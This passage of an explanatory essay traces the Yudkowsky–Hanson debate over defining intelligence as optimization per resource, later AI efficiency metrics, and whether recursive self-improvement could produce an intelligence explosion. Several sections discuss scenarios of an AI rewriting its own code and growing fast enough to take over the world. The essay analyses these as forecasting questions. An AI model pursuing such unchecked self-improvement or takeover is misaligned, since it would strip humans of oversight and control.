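Both men wrote as if an observer could list a system's resources. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed that something is a resource if it can serve several goals and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. This gives a sensible answer about the essay. The writer has spent only time and energy, not the thousand memories, because remembering something doesn't use it up. In the example of the idiot with the password, the definition correctly counts the money as a resource but not the password, which doesn't run out.

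But the commenter concluded that there is no point in asking how efficiently an agent achieves its goals as a whole, which is a problem for the ratio. What counts as a resource depends on what the agent ultimately wants, and its complete set of goals already covers everything it would like to save. Efficiency matters for intermediate goals, where whatever is left over can go to something else. Another reader made a similar point about the definition, arguing that if frugality matters in some problem, the goal can include it, and wasteful solutions will then rank lower without any division.

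A later reader asked whether the definition was circular. The natural candidate for a universal resource is usable energy, but whether energy is usable depends on the agent. Nobody in 1850 could use uranium ore as fuel. If "usable" means that some intelligent system could put the energy to work, then the definitions of intelligence and resources depend on each other. Any finite agent will be unable to use some sources, so one cannot avoid the problem by imagining an agent advanced enough to use them all. The reader suggested that measuring an agent's computing hardware by its physical size would be worse, because the most "intelligent" things might then be black holes.

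An observer can avoid the circle by listing resources, such as processor time and electricity, and comparing systems' efficiency using that list. This is good enough for comparing two chess programs, but it means that efficiency is no longer a property of the mind alone, since a different list may reverse the result.

### What became of the ratio

The definition reappeared almost unchanged in a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. When Muehlhauser asked for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, one reader sided with Hanson. The reader wrote that adding money or hardware makes many agents more powerful without any innovation. Innovation, the reader argued, improves the function that turns resources into power, and the word "intelligence" is meant to describe that function. The reader added that giving people more money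 than they can use well doesn't make them stupider.

Someone replied that the ratio counts only the resources needed for the task. A person who can solve a problem for five dollars can still do so after receiving a million. The reader accepted this, perhaps too quickly. The reply works for a problem that is either solved or not, but an open-ended goal, such as designing the best possible airplane, has no "needed" amount of resources, and the ratio falls as the work continues.

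By 2013 the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* still defined intelligence, in words, as optimization power divided by resources used. It reasoned that if two agents are equally able to get what they want, the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent. It called this an imprecise working definition and argued that the imprecision was tolerable, since engineers had made progress on self-driving cars for decades without agreeing on what counted as one. A footnote proposed a stricter version, with a standard set of goals and environments and "a penalty for resource use". A penalty would avoid some of the odd effects of a ratio, but someone would still have to decide how many bits a given amount of computing is worth.

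In the same year, Yudkowsky restated the definition without dividing by resources. He now wrote that human engineering differs from natural selection by being faster and computationally more efficient. He added that he had invented the definition for other purposes and that it "might not be apt" for reasoning about an intelligence explosion, because the narrowness of a target doesn't correspond to much that historians can observe. He proposed instead to study returns on investment, meaning how much more cognitive work a system gets by investing cognitive work in improving itself. Hanson had recommended a similar kind of question in 2008.

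*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, describes intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it, and leaves out the ratio. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares this to defining an engine as anything that turns other forms of energy into motion. A hamster wheel and a rocket both fit that definition, however much fuel they use.

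The term "efficiency" is still used there, but with a different meaning. A fox jumps for some grapes, fails, decides that they are sour, and later refuses to pay a rabbit a small amount to fetch them. Either the fox wanted the grapes and should have paid, or it didn't and should have saved its energy. Inefficiency in this sense is spending something for nothing or passing up a free gain. An observer can recognize it without a rate of exchange between grapes and energy, so Hanson's objection doesn't apply. But using many resources no longer makes a system less efficient, so an AI that filled a continent with computers would be fully efficient if it wasted none of them.

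### Measures that do divide

Researchers now routinely divide the performance of AI systems by the cost of running them. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) explicitly based their measure on the economics of production. They divided the average cost of one attempt at a problem by the probability of a correct answer. If an attempt costs two cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs eight cents on average.

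They tested language models from 2024 and early 2025, allowing a human expert to take over any problem the expert could solve more cheaply. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, o1 cost $2.85 per correct answer and Llama cost $15.33. Which model was more efficient depended on the task, as one would expect from a production function.

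Erol and colleagues can legitimately divide by resources because they hold the problem fixed and count every correct answer equally. Attempts are independent, so doubling the budget doubles the expected number of successes. The costs come from the prices companies charge for processing text, so the resources already have a market value. Yudkowsky said he couldn't make these assumptions about a mind in general.

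Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, divided accuracy by electrical power. They ran more than 20 models small enough for personal computers on about a million queries, and found that accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. A watt is a rate of energy use, so a chip that finishes sooner at the same power scores no higher. When they divided by total energy instead, the improvement was a factor of 18, more than three times as large.

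To get either figure, Saad-Falcon and colleagues fixed the set of queries, scored each answer as right or wrong, ran one query at a time and counted only the power drawn by the AI chip. A chat answer counted as right if it at least tied with a larger model's. This scoring limits further gains. The factor of 3.1 came from a rise in the share of successful answers from 23.2% to 71.3%, and a perfect model could raise that share by only another factor of 1.4. A system that got 45% right at 10 watts would also score higher than one that got 80% right at 20, though the second might be more useful to someone who needs the harder questions answered.

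*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to Yudkowsky's original proposal because it concerns bits per joule of energy. It treats comparisons as meaningful only if researchers state where the system ends, how long they observe it and which energy use they count. It recommends the ratio for comparing designs on a fixed benchmark under such conventions, but not as a "universal intelligence score".

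## One general ability or many, and the intelligence explosion

Measuring performance on a benchmark requires choosing which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. Hanson thought these choices were the hard part. In the comment on production functions that Yudkowsky quoted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Hanson said an economist would have to group diverse tasks so that their results add up to a single output, and also group the system's inputs and features. Someone would then have to say which of those inputs or features "count as its 'intelligence.'"

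### Adding up different tasks

Suppose one program scores 90 on chess and 10 on legal questions, and another scores 45 on both. The first program has the higher average if the two subjects count equally (50 to 45), but the second does if law counts three times as much as chess (45 to 30).

Economists usually take such weights from market prices, which Yudkowsky had rejected as a foundation. Replacing prices with bits of optimization would give every task the same unit, but one trivial task could then outweigh everything else in the total. For example, a program that prints ten million zeros can score nearly ten million bits.

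Legg and Hutter, whose verbal definition came close to Yudkowsky's, did specify weights. Their 2007 formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ that gives rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe therefore has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 40.

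Some unequal weighting is necessary because, by the "no free lunch" theorems, all methods would tie without it. Legg and Hutter assume that simple worlds matter most, which is sensible for an agent that might end up anywhere. But a courtroom would then count for almost nothing, because simulating one would take an enormous program. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a language could include a one-word command for simulating courtrooms. Nobody can compute K in general, so a practical test has to use a substitute.

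One commenter on Yudkowsky's posts asked whether a human or an octopus is more intelligent on the ocean floor. Yudkowsky's "cross-domain" requirement suggests that the human is, because people have learned to build submarines, while octopuses have built nothing for use on land. The comparison is harder when each system can do things the other can't.

### What a general concept adds to economics

Hanson also had difficulty deciding which features of a system count as its intelligence. A commenter observed that IQ test designers handle this by banning mechanical aids and fixing the time, which leaves people with only the resources that can't be taken away, such as education and genes. Computer Go contests, however, let entrants bring their own hardware, so a faster processor counts as part of the player.

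In *Intelligence in Economics*, Yudkowsky tried to answer Hanson's question, as he understood it, about what economists would gain from a general concept of intelligence. He argued that economics depends on interchangeable goods and repeatable processes. For example, people can repeatedly turn three units of steel and one of labor into a truck that carries five units of grain between Chicago and Manchester every week. If no two things were interchangeable, economists would face one enormous game theory problem, with no regularities to simplify it. Scientific knowledge is close to that condition. Economists can count scientists' salaries or citations, but no currency measures how much a paper adds to what people know.

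Yudkowsky argued that people use intelligence to choose a truck's design from an exponentially large number of ways to arrange the steel. A better design needs less steel or less labor. To explain where designs come from, he worked backward. Car designers and hedge-fund traders have different skills, which they learned at different schools. Different academic traditions built those schools, each adding to its own stock of knowledge. But the people in all these traditions have the same brain architecture, because their brains grow from mostly the same genes. Without those brains, he argued, there would be no cars. He added that this is a separate matter from how much differences in IQ affect the economy.

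A commenter asked what any of this did to "constrain your expectations about economics". A useful concept should explain something that standard economics cannot, or at least restate its results more simply. For an economist comparing two car companies, Yudkowsky's chain does neither. Both companies need human brains, just as both need oxygen, so the brain architecture they share can't explain why one does better.

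Somebody replied that a theory for building AI doesn't have to be useful in economics. Yudkowsky had a stronger answer available, which is that brain architecture has hardly varied throughout economic history, and an AI project would change it. In the same post, he had asked why humans get a higher return on capital than chimpanzees, whose brain architecture does differ from ours. Economists have little data on such cases, so the concept could be of no use in today's economics and still matter for forecasting AI.

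In *Seq Rerun Intelligence in Economics*, a later discussion of the post, a reader argued that economists do neglect intelligence, because they assume that anyone can buy the expertise to build a standard car. The reader also measured investors in bits, counting one bit for each doubling of capital relative to the market. Someone who beats the market by 25% a year gains about a third of a bit annually, or about 16 bits over fifty years. Each year's gain might come from hundreds of decisions, each only slightly better than a coin toss. Good judgment is evidently scarce and hard to copy, but that doesn't show whether the investor and the car designer use the same ability.

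The Less Wrong post *The Futility of Intelligence* recommends removing the word "intelligence" from claims about AI. For example, the claim that a friendly AI is going to use its "superhuman intelligence" to work out what humanity wants becomes the claim that it is going to work out what humanity wants. The shorter version makes it obvious that nobody has explained how. The post also suggests replacing "intelligence" with "magic".

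### Why the answer matters for foom

If one ability drives progress in every field, a machine that improves this ability in itself also gets better at making further improvements. But each improvement helps with only a few tasks if ability consists of many separate skills, and progress is then likely to come from many people working on different things.

A commenter on *Intelligence in Economics* illustrated the feedback with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. This one searches for clever ways to make the code faster. When it compiles itself, it speeds up, so it can search more deeply in the same time and may produce still faster code on the next round. If the first round adds a gain of r, and each later gain is r times the one before, the final speed relative to the original is:

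1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the compiler ends up twice as fast as it began, and with r = 0.9 it ends up ten times as fast. At r = 1 the sum grows without limit.

The commenter wrote that real software has been disappointing because the tricks work once, add a tiny improvement the second time and make things worse the third. In a nuclear reactor, by contrast, each round of neutron multiplication resembles the last. The commenter concluded that self-improving AI depends on whether intelligence has a unifying theme that someone could write down or each advance is unique and never "more of the same".

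Yudkowsky had already argued for feedback in June 2008, in a post that he and Hanson later reprinted. He separated the process that optimizes from the things it produces. Natural selection produces cats, which don't improve natural selection in turn. Scientists build on earlier science, but they use the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Inventions that change the optimizing process itself, as sex changed natural selection, are rare. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code could change every part of its optimizing process.

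Hanson replied that this seemed to predict that the largest jumps in growth would coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He found that, of five dramatic events in the fossil record, none belonged to the first group and perhaps two belonged to the second. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

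In November Yudkowsky answered that growth is a poor measure of optimization. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy to hunt 20% better. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the wolf population will fall as better wolves replace worse ones. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he hoped there were other data to connect them to. This was a fair demand, because the wolf example shows how a rise in optimization could go unnoticed but gives no evidence that one occurred.

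Hanson also thought we should choose abstractions to suit our purpose. A hammer's length and mass help predict how hard it hits, while its texture and color matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. To analyze a system whose overall capability is growing, he preferred the concepts of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested on other systems.

Yudkowsky was moving closer to those concepts than he acknowledged. Three weeks after questioning whether production functions could handle intelligence, he began to describe optimization partly in terms of "optimization efficiency". He defined this as a curve relating search power to the resources invested, which is a production function.

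By December, Hanson complained that there was little core argument to answer. He estimated that an AI would need to grow by more than twenty factors of ten, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportance to taking over the world in a week. Yudkowsky said this misdescribed his view. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth by two to six factors of ten before the AI had advanced nanotechnology. He thought human reasoning has so many visible flaws that correcting them would speed up the mental work of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

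### Architecture or content

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular kind of work. Hanson said it was more like "betterness". New York is a better city than most, he argued, because of thousands of small things. If somebody built a better-designed city in the desert, few people would move there, because a city's value comes mostly from the people and activities already in it. Hanson thought that minds similarly get most of their power from content, meaning the facts, routines and strategies they have collected, and much less from architecture, the general design that lets them learn.

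Yudkowsky's best evidence was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. A chimpanzee's brain has almost the same areas as a human brain and is about a quarter of the size, yet four chimpanzees can't compete with one person. A modest change in design seems to have opened up every field of knowledge at once. Hanson attributed human success to culture. Once people could pass on what they learned through language, knowledge accumulated without further changes to the brain. He granted that something had changed in humans, but asked how many more changes like that were left for an AI team to find, which a single example can't settle.

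They also disagreed about Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified itself but eventually stopped finding improvements. Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough, and then built Cyc, a system with a huge stock of facts. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc hadn't taken off either. Large language models have since provided some evidence for both sides, since one general architecture can learn law, chemistry and programming, but only by training on an enormous amount of human writing.

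Yudkowsky also cited the g factor, but called it "pretty weak evidence". People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most correlation, and call it g. Hanson replied that the correlation need not come from a single mechanism. People who are clever in one way may have children with people who are clever in another, or brains may differ in some general resource that helps with everything.

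AI systems show the same pattern. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The scores correlated positively and yielded a general factor. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, but the gains shrank as models grew.

Hanson's resource explanation fits this well. Suppose law and arithmetic use separate parts of a network, but both skills improve with more parameters. Large models will then beat small ones at both, and a statistician will find a common factor even though the skills share no mechanism. A better test for a shared mechanism would be to train a model of fixed size on one task and see whether it improves at unrelated ones.

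In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman performance in some areas with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within the same area. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argue that any way of reducing this to one number is arbitrary. A system can therefore make a foolish mistake and still have general intelligence, or score high on an IQ test and lack other abilities.

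This is less of a problem for foom than for a universal score. The compiler's feedback requires r to stay high, and it doesn't matter whether one ability or fifty keep it there. A system that was hopeless at law could still improve itself if it was good at every task that AI research requires, but remaining poor at any one of those tasks would stop it.

### Returns on reinvestment

In 2013 Yudkowsky reframed the issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, called k, plays the same role as the commenter's r. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, with the same k, output would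 have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of an explosion depends on how long each round takes as well as on the multiplier. An AI that improves by rewriting its software can begin the next round much sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky set out an argument for each of three possibilities. If k is below one, self-improvement dies out. Many problems need exponentially more computing for linear gains, so an amount of work w may return only log(w) in improvement. A million units of work would then yield about 20 units of improvement (using base-2 logarithms), and reinvesting those 20 would add almost nothing. If k is slightly above one, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If k is well above one, self-improvement leads to an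 intelligence explosion. His main evidence for this was that human ancestors became much more capable without needing exponentially more evolution for each step, even though they could not redesign their own brains.

In a February 2013 post answering an older comment of Yudkowsky's, Hanson had already argued that most economic and biological growth processes also count as optimization. Whether AI belongs with them or in its own category therefore depends on what one considers a "basic" change in structure. He used the arrival of humans, farming and industry as weak evidence about the next such change. Each of these transitions spread its gains more equally than the one before, and all three seemed to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations.

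Hanson's later statements still focused on whether one project could pull ahead. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with resources "tiny on a global scale" finds a big innovation in AI architecture. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson argued that firms are already superintelligences of a kind, and that they improve only slowly. Yudkowsky had partly answered this in 2011, when he said that six billion humans are not six billion times as smart as one. A company can hire more people, but it can't enlarge their brains or connect them by anything faster than language.

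Improvements in AI could greatly speed up further improvements without this feedback being confined to one project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, a claim that doesn't depend on one team taking over. Hanson agreed in 2011 that growth might become very fast worldwide.

Economists have begun to estimate how the output of AI research depends on labor and computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily labor can replace computing power. If it is above one, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below one, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. This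 matters for foom because AI systems could supply vast amounts of research labor long before anyone could build the chip factories to match.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was well above one, which would allow an explosion driven by software alone. When they adjusted for the growing size of the leading models, and so for the computing power needed to run experiments at that scale, it was close to zero. The result depended on how they defined a unit of computing, which is the problem of grouping inputs that Hanson had raised in 2008.
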